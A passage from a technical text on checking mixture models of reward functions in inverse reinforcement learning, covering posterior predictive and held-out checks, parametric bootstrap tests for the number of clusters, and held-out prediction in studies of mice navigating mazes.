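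Let $X$ be the data and $\theta$ everything the model has to infer, which for a mixture of reward functions means the rewards, the cluster shares and the labels. The posterior is the probability distribution of $\theta$ given $X$. The analyst chooses a statistic $T$, which may depend on $\theta$ as well as on the data, and calculates

$$p = \Pr\big(T(X_{\text{rep}},\theta) \ge T(X,\theta) \mid X\big).$$

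$X_{\text{rep}}$ is a replicated data set, which has the same size and layout as the real one but comes from the fitted model. The calculation takes four steps:

1. Draw a value of $\theta$ from the posterior. The sampler that fitted the mixture already supplies such draws.
2. Simulate a replicated data set with that $\theta$, giving each demonstrator the same starting states and options as in the real data.
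3. Compute $T$ for the replicated data and for the real data, using the same $\theta$ both times.
4. Repeat many times. The fraction of draws in which the replicated value is at least as large as the real one is the estimate of $p$.

A value near 0 means the real statistic is higher than the model would normally produce, and a value near 1 means it is lower. In a mixture, the analyst must also decide whether step 2 keeps each demonstrator's label, which simulates the same demonstrators acting again, or draws a new one, which simulates different demonstrators from the same population. Keeping the labels makes the check more lenient, because they were already fitted to the real data.

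Suppose that 100 people each make 60 choices between two piles of coins. The larger pile has one extra coin in 20 of the choices, two in another 20 and four in the rest. Everyone values a coin at 1 and follows the softmax rule with β = 1, except that on a random 20% of choices they stop paying attention and pick either pile with equal probability. If the gap between the piles is $g$ coins, the probability of choosing the larger one is

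$$P(\text{correct}\mid g) = 0.8\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}} + 0.2\times\frac12.$$

An analyst unaware of the lapses fixes β at 1 and infers $w$, the value of a coin. The table compares the real probabilities of a correct choice with different models' predictions.

| Gap in coins | Real choices | Softmax matched at a gap of 1 ($w$ = 0.78) | Softmax fitted to all choices ($w$ = 0.59) | Mixture with a 20% "indifferent type" |
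|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.685 | 0.685 | 0.644 | 0.685 |
| 2 | 0.805 | 0.825 | 0.766 | 0.805 |
| 4 | 0.886 | 0.957 | 0.915 | 0.886 |

No single value of $w$ fits, because softmax errors become rarer as the stakes grow and errors from lapses do not. If the model matches the choices at a gap of 1, it predicts 0.957 at a gap of 4, where people score 0.886. Fitting all the choices at once spreads the misfit across the three gaps.

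Let $T$ be the number of errors at a gap of 4. The real data contain about 229 errors in 2,000 choices. Replicated data from the softmax fitted to all choices contain about 170, with a standard deviation of 16, so $p$ is about 0.0001. The check correctly shows that one softmax cannot describe these people.

### Using the data twice

A poorly chosen statistic would have missed the problem. Suppose the analyst checks the total number of extra coins that people gained by picking the larger pile. If $y_i$ is 1 for a correct choice and 0 for an error, the best-fitting $w$ solves

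$$\sum_i g_i\left(y_i - \frac{1}{1+e^{-w g_i}}\right)=0.$$

This equation sets the expected total of extra coins equal to the real total, so the replicated totals centre on the real one and $p$ is close to 0.5, however people choose. Maximum entropy IRL, a common variant of the method, has the same property for every feature in the reward function, because it fits the rewards by matching average feature totals. Checking those totals afterwards shows only that the fitting worked.

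Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019) analyse this problem in general in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*. A posterior predictive check uses the data twice, first to fit the posterior that generates the replicated data and then to judge those replicated data. If the statistic depends closely on what the model has fitted, its real and replicated values will agree even when the model is wrong. In their example, an analyst assumes that the data follow a normal distribution with known variance and checks the sample mean. The fitted mean is almost equal to the sample mean, so $p$ approaches 0.5 as the sample grows, even if the data come from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean.

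The double use also makes $p$ hard to interpret. When the model is correct, a calibrated p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a cutoff of 0.05 rejects a correct model 5% of the time. Ordinary posterior predictive p-values tend to bunch around 0.5. A value of 0.4 would be unremarkable for a calibrated check but might be surprising for one whose values nearly always lie close to 0.5.

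Other statisticians had proposed correcting this by comparing the p-value with p-values from simulated data sets. Moran and colleagues show that the correction can make $p$ uniform without making the check any better at finding errors. In the normal example, the corrected p-value is uniform for both normal and Cauchy data, so it still does not distinguish them.

Their remedy is to split the data. The analyst fits the model to one part, $X_{\text{obs}}$, and compares the replicated data with the other part, $X_{\text{new}}$:

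$$p_{\text{held-out}} = \Pr\big(T(X_{\text{rep}},\theta) \ge T(X_{\text{new}},\theta) \mid X_{\text{obs}}, X_{\text{new}}\big).$$

Moran and colleagues prove that this p-value is calibrated in large samples if the statistic is approximately normal and some technical conditions hold. They also fitted a regression with 100 coefficients to 50 observations. When the prior allowed large coefficients, the model fitted the noise, and the held-out check rejected it while the ordinary p-value stayed near 0.5. The two checks differed in the same way for a topic model of *New York Times* articles.

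Splitting leaves less data for both the fit and the check, makes the result depend on the split, and rules out statistics that need all the observations together. With demonstrators, the split should normally keep each person's choices together, because the theorem assumes independent data and one person's choices may resemble each other. If the analyst fits the coin model to 50 people and checks it on the other 50, the p-value for errors at a gap of 4 typically rises from 0.0001 to about 0.005, which is still low enough to reject the model.

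Some statistics miss errors even when the check uses held-out data. In the normal example, the held-out check detects Cauchy data because their sample mean doesn't converge as the sample grows. If the data came from a skewed distribution with the assumed variance, the sample mean would be approximately normally distributed in large samples, and the check would miss the error. The total number of extra coins is nearly as uninformative. At a threshold that rejects a correct model 5% of the time, the held-out check would reject the faulty softmax only about 6.5% of the time. Calibration limits false alarms, but the analyst still has to choose a statistic that the suspected error would change.

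### A false type that passes the check

After the softmax fails on errors at a gap of 4, the analyst may try a mixture that gives each choice its own label, as Choi and Kim's model did for each trajectory. The best fit has one cluster that values a coin at 1 and another that values it at 0. The second cluster accounts for 20% of choices and picks either pile with equal probability, so it looks like a type of person who is indifferent to money.

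This mixture predicts a correct choice with probability

$$0.8\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}} + 0.2\times\frac12,$$

which is the formula for attentive people who sometimes lapse. Choices are independent under both explanations, so the two also give every possible data set the same probability. No statistic based only on the choices can separate them, and neither more data nor a held-out sample would help. BIC can't decide either. If the second cluster's coin value is set to 0, the mixture has two parameters, a coin value and a share, and the lapse model also has two, a coin value and a lapse rate.

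The posterior predictive check that the softmax failed therefore passes with the indifferent cluster added, even though that cluster is spurious. Everyone values a coin at 1, and the cluster only fits choices people made while inattentive. The passed check supports the claim that 20% of choices look random, but not that 20% of people are indifferent.

### Average membership per person

The analyst can test the second claim if each person made several choices. If some people are indifferent most of the time, their choices should fall into the indifferent cluster more often than other people's do. If the cluster instead consists of lapses that affect everyone equally, about the same fraction of each person's choices should fall into it.

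For choice $j$ of person $i$, let $m_{ij}$ be the probability that the choice belongs to the indifferent cluster. By Bayes' rule, this is 0.1 divided by the total probability of what the person did. An error at a gap of 4 has a total probability of 0.114, so its membership is 0.87. A correct choice at the same gap has a membership of 0.11, and an error at a gap of 1, which an attentive person could easily make, has one of 0.32. The average for person $i$ over $n_i$ choices is

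$$M_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} m_{ij}.$$

When everyone lapses 20% of the time, each person's expected average is 0.20. With 60 choices each, the averages vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.022 across people, so nearly all lie between 0.16 and 0.24. If instead a fixed 20% of people were indifferent and the rest never lapsed, the indifferent people would average 0.35 and the others 0.16, giving a standard deviation of 0.076 across people. Even then, the averages would not be close to 0 and 1, because a single choice gives little evidence about its label.

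The analyst can turn this into a posterior predictive check by letting $T$ be the standard deviation of $M_i$ across people, computed with the same membership rule each time. To test the hypothesis of stable types, the analyst must simulate the replicated data from a mixture in which each person keeps one label for all 60 choices. With 100 people and the cluster rewards and shares above, most replicated values fall between 0.06 and 0.09. The real value is about 0.022, so the hypothesis fails. The check passes if the replicated data come from the mixture with a new label for each choice, but in that mixture nobody has a type.

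A narrow spread shows that the cluster is not a stable group of people, but it does not show that inattention is the cause. Everyone might want different things at different moments, which is how Sheng and colleagues interpret the switching in their mice. The statistic is also useless if each person made only one choice.

A wide spread is also ambiguous, because it can come from real, stable groups that differ in attention rather than reward. Suppose 80 people lapse on 10% of choices and 20 people lapse on 60%, so the overall rate is still 20%. The averages are then about 0.18 for the first group and 0.27 for the second, and the standard deviation is 0.043.

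### Other statistics for demonstrators

Error rates by value gap remain useful after the first check, especially if the study includes some very easy choices. Careless people with β = 0.5 and attentive people who sometimes lapse may have similar error rates at small gaps. At a gap of ten coins, the careless people err only 0.7% of the time, whereas people who lapse on 20% of choices still err 10% of the time. In a sequential task, the gap can be the difference in $Q^*$ between the best and second-best actions. The analyst should recompute this gap for each posterior draw because $Q^*$ depends on the fitted rewards.

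A mixture also assumes that choices are independent once the label and the situation are known, and the analyst can check this by counting how often one error follows another. At a gap of 4, the overall error rate is 11.4%. If lapses occur independently, the error rate just after an error is also 11.4%. If distraction tends to last, so that a lapse is followed by another 80% of the time, the rate after an error rises to about 36%, while the overall rate stays the same. The mixture with independent labels would then fail the check, because its replicated errors would be too scattered. A similar problem arises in growth mixtures when the model misspecifies how a child's scores depend on each other. Liu lists this among the causes of extra classes, which the model adds to reproduce the missing dependence.

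To look for differences in patience, the analyst can compare choices at different distances. The impatient people in the earlier example chose the far goal 95% of the time at one step and 29% at four. A cluster with γ fixed at 0.95 and one far-goal reward for both layouts cannot match both percentages. If the data contain equal numbers of choices at the two distances, the best fit predicts 74% and 54%. $T$ should be the difference between the two percentages, because the predicted overall share is close to the real one and pooling the layouts would hide the misfit.

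This check works only if each person keeps the same label in both layouts. If each trajectory has its own label, the mixture can put most trajectories from the one-step layout in a cluster whose reward favors the far goal, and most from the four-step layout in a cluster whose reward does not. The analyst should then average each person's cluster membership separately for each layout. If the same people switch clusters whenever the goal moves, the clusters reflect the distance to the goal.

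## Simulated growth curves: refitting the mixture to data with a known answer

Unlike a posterior predictive check, the parametric bootstrap can show how many clusters the method finds when the right answer is one. The result depends heavily on the model used to simulate the data, and studies of growth curves show that the bootstrap can fail badly when that model assumes the wrong shape for the errors.

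### The bootstrap likelihood ratio test

Suppose an analyst has fitted $K$ clusters and wants to know whether the data justify another. An extra cluster never lowers the best achievable likelihood, so the analyst needs to know whether it raises the likelihood by more than chance would. The usual measure of the gain is

$$G = 2\,(\log L_{K+1} - \log L_K).$$

The earlier test for proportional rewards compared a similar quantity with a chi-squared distribution. That doesn't work here. If there are really $K$ clusters, the extra one has a share of zero, and its reward function can take any value without changing the likelihood, which violates the assumptions behind the chi-squared result. Asparouhov and Muthén (2012), in *Using Mplus TECH11 and TECH14 to test the number of latent classes*, describe how to find the right distribution by simulation:

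1. Fit $K$ and $K+1$ clusters to the real data and calculate the observed gain.
2. Simulate a data set of the same size from the fitted $K$-cluster model.
3. Fit $K$ and $K+1$ clusters to the simulated data and calculate the gain again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and compare the observed gain with the simulated ones.

If $b$ of $B$ simulated gains are at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is

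$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}.$$

A low value counts against $K$ clusters. The formula adds 1 to the numerator and denominator because, if the $K$-cluster model is true, the real data set is another draw from it, and its gain is equally likely to take any of the $B+1$ places in the ranking. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that the more obvious formula, $b/B$, usually rejects true models too often. With 20 simulations and a threshold of 0.05, it rejects a true model 9.5% of the time.

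mclust's *Bootstrap Likelihood Ratio Test for the Number of Mixture Components*, a help page for an R package, has an example with data on the Old Faithful geyser. Going from one cluster to two gives a gain of 319, which none of the 999 simulations matches, so $p = 0.001$. A third cluster adds only 6.1, and $p = 0.56$, so the procedure stops at two.

The program has to search the real and simulated data equally well. If the search falls short only in the simulated data, the simulated gains are too small and the p-value is too low. Asparouhov and Muthén fitted classes to 17 kinds of antisocial behaviour reported by 7,326 young people. With 20 random starting points, the program did not find the best five-class solution more than once in any of five simulated data sets. It succeeded with 100.

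In that example the fifth class brought a gain of 398, and the test rejected every reasonable number of classes. Asparouhov and Muthén are not surprised, because nobody had designed the questions to sort people into classes. They suggest trying other models, including factor analysis, which describes continuous differences between people.

### One group that looks like two

*Extracting Spurious Latent Classes in Growth Mixture Modeling With Nonnormal Errors*, a 2016 study by Kiero Guerra-Peña and Douglas Steinley, used simulations to compare BIC, a sample-adjusted BIC with a lighter penalty for extra parameters, and the bootstrap test. False classes could appear when the repeated measures were non-normal, and also when only the covariates (background variables used as predictors) were non-normal. The bootstrap test did better than other likelihood ratio tests, but its error rate rose with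 the sample size and with heavier tails.

Guerra-Peña, García-Batista and colleagues (2020), in *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models*, extended this work and published the error rates for a similar design. They simulated five measurements per person from a single group whose average rose steadily, while individuals varied in starting level and rate of change. They generated 500 data sets for each combination of three distributions and four sample sizes, then fitted one-class and two-class models to each data set. The table shows how often each criterion wrongly selected two classes when the fitted model assumed normal errors. The skewed data have a skewness of 1.6 and an excess kurtosis of 4.

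| People | Normal data: BIC | Adjusted BIC | Bootstrap test | Skewed data: BIC | Adjusted BIC | Bootstrap test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35% | 99% | 3% | 32% | 99% | 2% |
| 200 | 9% | 67% | 3% | 15% | 79% | 4% |
| 800 | 3% | 27% | 3% | 41% | 88% | 41% |
| 3,200 | 0% | 8% | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With normal data, the bootstrap test works as intended at every sample size. It even avoids the false classes that BIC finds among 50 people, presumably because whatever favors a second class in small samples also favors one in the simulated data. With skewed data, the test is reliable only in the smaller samples. When the skewness is milder, the test still fails, but at larger sample sizes. At a skewness of 1 and an excess kurtosis of 2, it chose two classes in 14% of samples of 800 and 94% of samples of 3,200.

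Changing the error shape nearly eliminated the problem. When Guerra-Peña and colleagues used a skew-t distribution, which allows for lopsidedness and heavy tails, BIC chose two classes in less than 1% of data sets under every condition. They had simulated the data by transforming normal data to have the desired skewness and kurtosis, not by drawing from a skew-t distribution, so an approximately correct shape was enough. They could not run the bootstrap test with this model because their software did not offer it.

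### Why the simulated gains are too small

The coin example, in which 100 people share one reward function but sometimes lapse, shows how the bootstrap test fails. Adding the cluster of indifferent choices to a single softmax cluster improves the log-likelihood by about 0.0043 per choice on average, so the expected gain $G$ over 6,000 choices is about 52.

The simulated data come from the softmax model, so they contain no lapses. A second cluster can fit only chance variation in them, and its gain exceeds 6 in at most about 5% of simulations. None of 199 simulations is likely to produce a gain near 52, so the p-value will probably be 1/200, or 0.005.

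The test correctly rejects the model, which assumes that everyone has the same reward function and that nobody lapses. Only the second assumption is false, so the analyst is wrong to treat the rejection as evidence of a second reward function.

The misfit's contribution to $G$ grows in proportion to the number of choices, while the gains in data simulated from the softmax model stay about the same size, so in a large sample the error appears as a highly significant second cluster. With only five people, the misfit would contribute 2.6, which could easily be chance. If the analyst instead simulated from a one-reward model with lapses, the second cluster would gain about as much in the simulated data as in the real data, and the test would give no reason to add a reward function.

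### Simulating from the fitted clusters

Refitting can also show whether a method would recover clusters like the reported ones if they were real. This is a recovery test like Choi and Kim's, except that the simulated demonstrators come from the fitted mixture instead of reward functions the researchers chose.

Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, recommend two checks of this kind to psychologists who model learning and choice. In parameter recovery, researchers simulate data with known parameter values and check whether fitting the model recovers them. In model recovery, they simulate data from each candidate model, fit all the candidates to every data set, and count how often the comparison selects the model that generated the data.

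Poor recovery is a good reason to distrust a set of clusters. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a study of how people learn what others value, found that the correlation between true and recovered values fell from 0.97 to 0.44 as the utility function grew from one parameter to nine. For the seven-parameter model that BIC had selected, the correlation was 0.63. If the reward weights in a mixture recover this badly, the analyst should not interpret small differences between clusters.

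Good recovery is much less informative, because the data are simulated as if the fitted clusters were real, so spurious clusters can pass the check. For example, a model with a fixed β can split careful and careless people into two spurious clusters. Simulating from that mixture creates people who really do have two different reward functions. With enough choices per person, the refit will find both groups again, with nearly the right rewards and memberships.

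Wilson and Collins call successful parameter recovery a "best-case scenario", since real behaviour almost certainly comes from something more complicated than the fitted model. The recovery test in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) has this limitation, because its simulated people followed the fitted model's own policies. The test checked whether refitting could recover differences in how people's planning depth varies between situations. For one measure, the refit returned a median of 0.25 when the generating value was 0.43. The paper notes that independently generated policies would be needed to separate a change in foresight from noise that varies with the situation.

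Wilson and Collins advise simulating parameters across the range found in the real data, because recovery can work in one range and fail in another. In their two-armed slot-machine task, recovery of β was best between about 1 and 10, so good recovery in that range would be little evidence that the method works for people with β = 0.5.

They also recommend modelling processes that are of no interest in themselves. In another simulation, some people were biased towards the left or right machine. A model without a bias term recovered their learning rates and β poorly, and adding the term greatly improved the recovery of both. In a reward mixture, differences in temperature and patience may be processes of this kind.

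Model recovery can expose spurious clusters if the candidates include a one-reward model in which people differ in temperature or patience. *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer* reports a recovery test of two psychological models, with 120 data sets simulated from each. The model that generated the data won in 104 of the 120 sets for one model and 101 for the other. Researchers could do the same with a one-reward model and a three-reward mixture. Comparing only two-reward and three-reward mixtures would leave out the explanation that most needs testing, which is that people share one reward function and differ in temperature or patience.

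### Simulating from a single reward function

To measure how many clusters a method invents, the analyst gives every simulated demonstrator the same reward function and lets them differ in other ways:

1. Fit a model with one shared reward function in which demonstrators vary in temperature, discount or both. Include lapses if the earlier checks suggested them.
2. Simulate a data set from this model with the same number of demonstrators, trajectories per demonstrator and starting states as the real one.
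3. Run the original clustering method on it, including the fixed β and γ that may have caused the problem.
4. Record the number of clusters, then repeat.

In the third step, an analyst can easily make the mistake of refitting with a better method than the one used originally. The simulations then show how many spurious clusters the better method produces, which does not explain the clusters already found.

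Suppose the original method found three clusters in the real data, and 199 one-reward simulations gave these results:

| Clusters found | Simulations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88 |
| 2 | 65 |
| 3 | 35 |
| 4 | 9 |
| 5 | 2 |

Three or more clusters appeared in 35 + 9 + 2 = 46 simulations. The p-value is therefore

$$p = \frac{46+1}{199+1} = \frac{47}{200} = 0.235.$$

The method finds at least three clusters almost a quarter of the time when there is only one reward function, so by the usual standard of 0.05 the count is no evidence of different rewards. More simulations are unlikely to change this, because the standard error of the simulated proportion is about 0.03 and the true p-value is probably between 0.17 and 0.30. If the real data had produced five clusters, the p-value would have been 3/200, or 0.015, and this one-reward model would have been a poor explanation of the count.

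A high p-value does not show that everyone has the same reward, because the method might find three clusters just as often when there are three genuine types. The analyst should therefore also simulate from several reward functions. If 90% of those simulations give three or more clusters, that result is 3.9 times as likely with several reward functions as with one. Someone who gave several reward functions a prior probability of 50% would raise it to 80%, and someone who started at 20% would raise it to about 49%. Wilson and Collins recommend this use of Bayes' rule because recovery rates can mislead on their own. In one of their examples, a model of random responding always fitted best when it had generated the data, but it had generated only 54% of the datasets that it fitted best.

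The number of clusters also doesn't show how different they are. From the same 199 refits, the analyst can calculate the gain $G$ from one cluster to three, or the distance between the clusters' reward functions. The real clusters might be further apart than those in nearly every simulation, even if their number is typical. That would be evidence against the one-reward model, though a kind of noise missing from the simulations could still be the cause.

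### Choosing the one-reward model

The choice of one-reward model can determine the result in advance. If the model is too simple, any unusual behaviour looks like evidence of another type, as the lapses did in the coin example. A model that is too flexible, such as one with freely varying attention levels, can fit behaviour that actually comes from differences in reward.

Hennig and Lin (2015), in *Flexible parametric bootstrap for testing homogeneity against clustering*, propose simulating from a model that includes all the structure in the data that the researcher would not interpret as clustering. For reward clusters, the definition of a spurious cluster largely determines what to include. The model should let demonstrators differ in temperature, patience and perception, but not in reward. Resampling the real demonstrators, as in the ordinary bootstrap, would not work because it would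 copy any clusters in the real data into the new data.

The choice of model to simulate from can change the conclusion. Hennig and Lin clustered 80 snail species according to which of 34 Aegean islands they inhabit. Eight clusters gave the best BIC, and the clustering looked highly significant against data simulated from a single normal distribution. But a species that lives on one island is more likely to live on neighbouring islands, and some islands support more species than others. In a second model, each simulated species starts on one island and spreads to others, with a tendency to spread to neighbouring islands that is estimated from the data. Compared with these simulations, the evidence for clusters was no longer significant ($p = 0.0697$), and it was stronger for two clusters than for eight.

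Another of their examples, the daily methadone doses of 314 patients over 180 days, resembles a set of trajectories. In the one-group model, all patients shared the same probabilities of moving from one dose to another, with separate probabilities for days when they received new prescriptions. With one clustering method, solutions with five to ten clusters looked more stable in the real data than in the simulations, but a test that combined the results for all numbers of clusters gave $p = 0.475$. Choosing the best-looking number of clusters before testing would have exaggerated the evidence. An analyst who tried several values of $\alpha$ or $K$ on the real demonstrators should therefore repeat that selection in every simulation.

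Where possible, the analyst should estimate the amount of variation in the one-reward model from data not used in the clustering, such as results from a separate task that measures patience. If the analyst has to use the same data, the estimate may include variation caused by real differences in reward. The simulated demonstrators will then vary too much, and the method may split them into more clusters than it should, which makes genuine types harder to detect.

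The one-reward model should also pass posterior predictive checks on statistics such as error rates by value gap. Adjusting it until it produces three clusters would guarantee the conclusion.

BIC can help an analyst choose among one-reward models, but the comparison should not include models with more clusters. In Guerra-Peña and colleagues' skewed samples of 3,200, which each contained only one group, a two-class model with symmetric, heavy-tailed errors had the lowest average BIC. Among the one-class models, the skew-t had the lowest average. The symmetric model converged in fewer than half of those samples, so its averages are less reliable. Similarly, an analyst can hold the number of reward functions at one and compare models with varied temperatures, varied discounts and lapses.

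If several one-reward models remain plausible, the analyst should show the result for each. Suppose three or more clusters appear in 2 of 199 simulations when everyone has the same temperature and discount, in 19 when only temperature varies, and in 46 when both vary. The p-values are 0.015, 0.10 and 0.235. The case for different rewards then depends on whether people vary in temperature and discount as much as the simulations assume.

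Hennig and Lin point out that non-significant results are safer to interpret than significant ones. A non-significant result means the researcher has found a model without clusters that can explain the apparent clustering, even if that model is somewhat improvised. A significant result rules out only the model that generated the simulations, with its particular parameter values. Hennig and Lin therefore suggest repeating the test with slightly different parameter values.

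### The cost of repeated fits

Fitting a reward mixture even once can be slow. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) describes the difficulty as one optimisation inside another, because the method has to infer rewards while estimating which hidden intention produced each piece of behaviour. The standard Bayesian approach, described in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020), also solves the planning problem again for every reward function it samples.

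Suppose solving the planning problem takes a hundredth of a second, each of three clusters needs 2,000 sampled reward functions, and the analyst uses ten random starts. One fit takes 10 minutes, and 199 fits take about 33 hours. The simulations are independent, so 20 processors could finish in under two hours. A larger environment could make even the parallel run impractical.

Newer methods need less computation for each fit. The method of Bajgar and colleagues, for example, avoids repeated planning by starting from the action values. Such approximations could create clusters of their own, so the analyst should use the same method on the real and simulated data. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that samplers which converge on the exact posterior, though slow, remain useful for measuring how far faster approximations depart from it. An analyst could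 run one on a few of the simulated data sets to check the faster method.

*Estimation and Inference by Stochastic Optimization* (2022) discusses bootstrap methods that save time by starting from the original estimate and taking only a few optimisation steps for each new data set. These could give margins of error for the rewards in a fixed set of clusters. They are less suitable for choosing the number of clusters, because the best solution with an extra cluster may be far from the starting point. In the growth-curve simulations, fitting two skew-t classes to samples of 3,200 people took more than 30 times as long as fitting one class.

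Stopping early can save more time. With 199 planned simulations, the p-value can be 0.05 or lower only if at most nine of them match or exceed the observed number of clusters. Once ten simulations have done so, the result cannot be significant and the analyst can stop. In the example with three clusters, this would happen after about 43 simulations on average.

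## Mice in a maze: predicting demonstrators left out of the fit

The results of refitting to simulated data depend on which one-reward model the analyst simulates from. Held-out prediction instead tests the clusters on real behaviour left out of the fit. Researchers who infer several reward functions from animal behaviour rely on it heavily and usually hold out trajectories. Holding out whole animals or mazes would test different claims.

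### One reward function for each stretch of behaviour

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, developed hierarchical inverse Q-learning for animals that change goals partway through a trajectory. Each step has a hidden label, which they call an intention, and each intention has its own reward function. The labels follow a Markov chain, so the probability of the next intention depends only on the current one. Apart from a factor for the environment, a trajectory with labels $z_0,\dots,z_n$ has probability

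$$\Pi_{z_0}\,\pi_{z_0}(a_0\mid s_0)\prod_{t=1}^{n}\Lambda_{z_{t-1}z_t}\,\pi_{z_t}(a_t\mid s_t).$$

$\Pi_k$ is the probability of starting with intention $k$, $\Lambda_{jk}$ is the probability of switching from $j$ to $k$, and $\pi_k$ is the softmax policy for reward function $r_k$.

The researcher sets the number of intentions, $K$, and the method fits the rest, including $\Pi$ and $\Lambda$, by EM. It works like the earlier EM method for whole trajectories, except that each step has its own probability of belonging to each intention. Every animal has β = 1 and the same fixed γ.

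When the environment is known, refitting a reward function means counting how often the animal took each action in each state and solving for rewards that reproduce those frequencies. The reward can depend freely on state and action, so some reward function will match the frequencies at any γ, as shown earlier. A high held-out likelihood in the same maze therefore supports the choice frequencies and the pattern of switching, but is very little evidence for the rewards.

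In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that a related model was similarly insensitive to γ. For mice wandering an empty arena, the results were much the same with γ = 0.7 as with γ = 0.95.

### Rewards that drift instead of switching

Zhu and colleagues compared their method with dynamic IRL, which Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, introduced. In dynamic IRL the reward changes smoothly:

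$$r_t(s)=\sum_k w_{k,t}\,u_k(s),\qquad w_{k,t}=w_{k,t-1}+\epsilon_{k,t},\qquad \epsilon_{k,t}\sim N(0,\sigma^2).$$

Each $u_k$ is a goal map, which assigns a reward to every place, and $w_{k,t}$ is its weight at time $t$. A small $\sigma$ keeps the weights from changing quickly. Some such restriction is necessary because, as *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, a reward that varies over time can be ambiguous at every step.

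Dynamic IRL has no temperature parameter because larger weights already make choices less random. If a tired mouse simply became careless, all its weights would shrink together. But in the thirsty mice in the labyrinth, the weight on water fell while the weight on home rose, so a change in noise cannot be the whole explanation.

### Better predictions in a simulated grid

The first comparison used a 5×5 grid in which the true switching was known. A simulated expert headed for the far corner and had a 30% chance of changing policy each time it hit a barrier, either giving up and heading back or resuming. If the episode reached the eighth step, the expert had a 50% chance of giving up. Zhu and colleagues generated 1,024 trajectories and used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and predicts each part from a fit to the other four.

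They plot the resulting likelihoods without tabulating them, but the order they describe is clear. When each method used one reward function, theirs already predicted better than dynamic IRL. They attribute this to the algorithm that infers the rewards, which had also outperformed maximum entropy IRL in earlier work. Adding a second intention improved their method almost to the level of the expert's true policy, but helped dynamic IRL little. Varying $\sigma$ from 0.01 to 10 made little difference.

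The gap between the two methods therefore reflects both a better algorithm and a better account of switching. Only comparing one intention with two within the same method isolates the effect of accounting for switching, and in this grid the second intention was real.

Even here, better prediction did not always mean more accurate rewards. Zhu and colleagues also measured the expected value difference, for which lower is better. Their two-intention model scored 5.58 for the goal of reaching the far corner, but dynamic IRL scored 2.97 with the best choice of $\sigma$. Dynamic IRL did poorly on the other goal. Sheng and colleagues found a similar result in their version of the grid. Their two-intention model had the highest held-out likelihood, but a single reward function had a smaller error for the far corner (2.06 compared with 2.40) and a larger one for giving up (6.74 compared with 5.60).

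### Two cohorts in a labyrinth

The real maze has 127 nodes and four possible actions. Two cohorts of ten mice explored it in the dark for seven hours. The mice in one cohort were thirsty and could drink at a port inside the maze, at most once every 90 seconds. The others had free access to water outside the experiment and no port in the maze.

Zhu and colleagues fitted one to four intentions to each cohort. Their method predicted held-out trajectories better than dynamic IRL for both cohorts, and its likelihood for the thirsty mice rose markedly as they added intentions. They chose two intentions for each cohort because that number gave the lowest BIC. The thirsty mice had a "thirsty" intention that led to the port and a "tired" one that led back to the entrance. The other cohort had an "exploring" intention and a "tired" one.

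A reward function for this maze has 127 × 4 = 508 entries, so BIC charges heavily for each extra intention. The held-out likelihood has no such charge. Sheng and colleagues give five-fold cross-validated values for the thirsty mice, and for a large set of recordings in which people operated a robot arm:

| Intentions | Mice: log-likelihood per step | Robot arm: log-likelihood per step |
|---|---|---|
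| 1 | −0.871 | −2.522 |
| 2 | −0.760 | −1.813 |
| 3 | −0.646 | −1.430 |
| 4 | −0.587 | −1.166 |
| 5 | −0.546 | −0.969 |
| 6 | −0.521 | −0.824 |

Sheng and colleagues report three intentions for the mice, although the best held-out score would imply at least six. They reject the higher number because, they say, extra intentions cut trajectories into fragments that nobody can name.

Part of the rise may come from information about the action the model is supposed to predict. The network that assigns intentions in the maze takes both the current state and the current action as input, so the action leaks into the test score if the score uses those assignments. In the extreme case, four intentions could each stand for one of the four actions. The network would then assign the intention that matches its input action, and the score would be perfect. A fair test would give the model only information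 from before the action.

Ke and colleagues improved prediction in the same maze without adding reward functions. Their model includes Zhu and colleagues' method as its simplest version and extends it by letting the switching depend on the mouse's location and the reward depend on where the mouse had just been. With the number of reward functions fixed at three, both changes raised the held-out likelihood, and a longer memory raised it further. A fourth reward function mainly split exploration into two modes with similar reward maps.

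They also ran a simulation with two true reward maps, one for home and one for water. The water map gave reward only for arriving at the port or leaving it. Every version with switching correctly used more than one reward function and predicted held-out trajectories better than a single reward function did, but only the version with both extensions recovered the rewards accurately.

### Nine mice and two water spouts

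In the reversal-learning task, a thirsty mouse chooses between two spouts, one of which gives water. Once the mouse has chosen well for long enough, the water moves to the other spout. Zhu and colleagues had data from nine mice, with at least seven sessions each and about 87 choices per session. They described the mouse's state by its last three choices and their outcomes, because a history of three gave the highest held-out likelihood.

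Models with several intentions predicted held-out choices much better than a model with one. BIC was consistent with either two or three intentions, and the researchers chose three because that model was easier to interpret biologically. Under "exploitation", the mouse stays after a success and switches after a failure, and it chooses correctly 86% of the time. Under "disengaged", it tends to stay after a success but chooses roughly at random after a failure, and it is correct 64% of the time. Under "exploration", it keeps switching regardless of the outcome, and it is correct 56% of the time.

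These are useful descriptions of strategy, but the mouse may want water equally in all three. The disengaged intention resembles the lapses in the coin example, where inattentive choices looked like indifference to money. The mouse may explore because it believes the water has moved. Since the reward function can depend on the recent history of choices, it can fit differences in attention or belief as easily as differences in what the mouse wants.

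### What the folds left out

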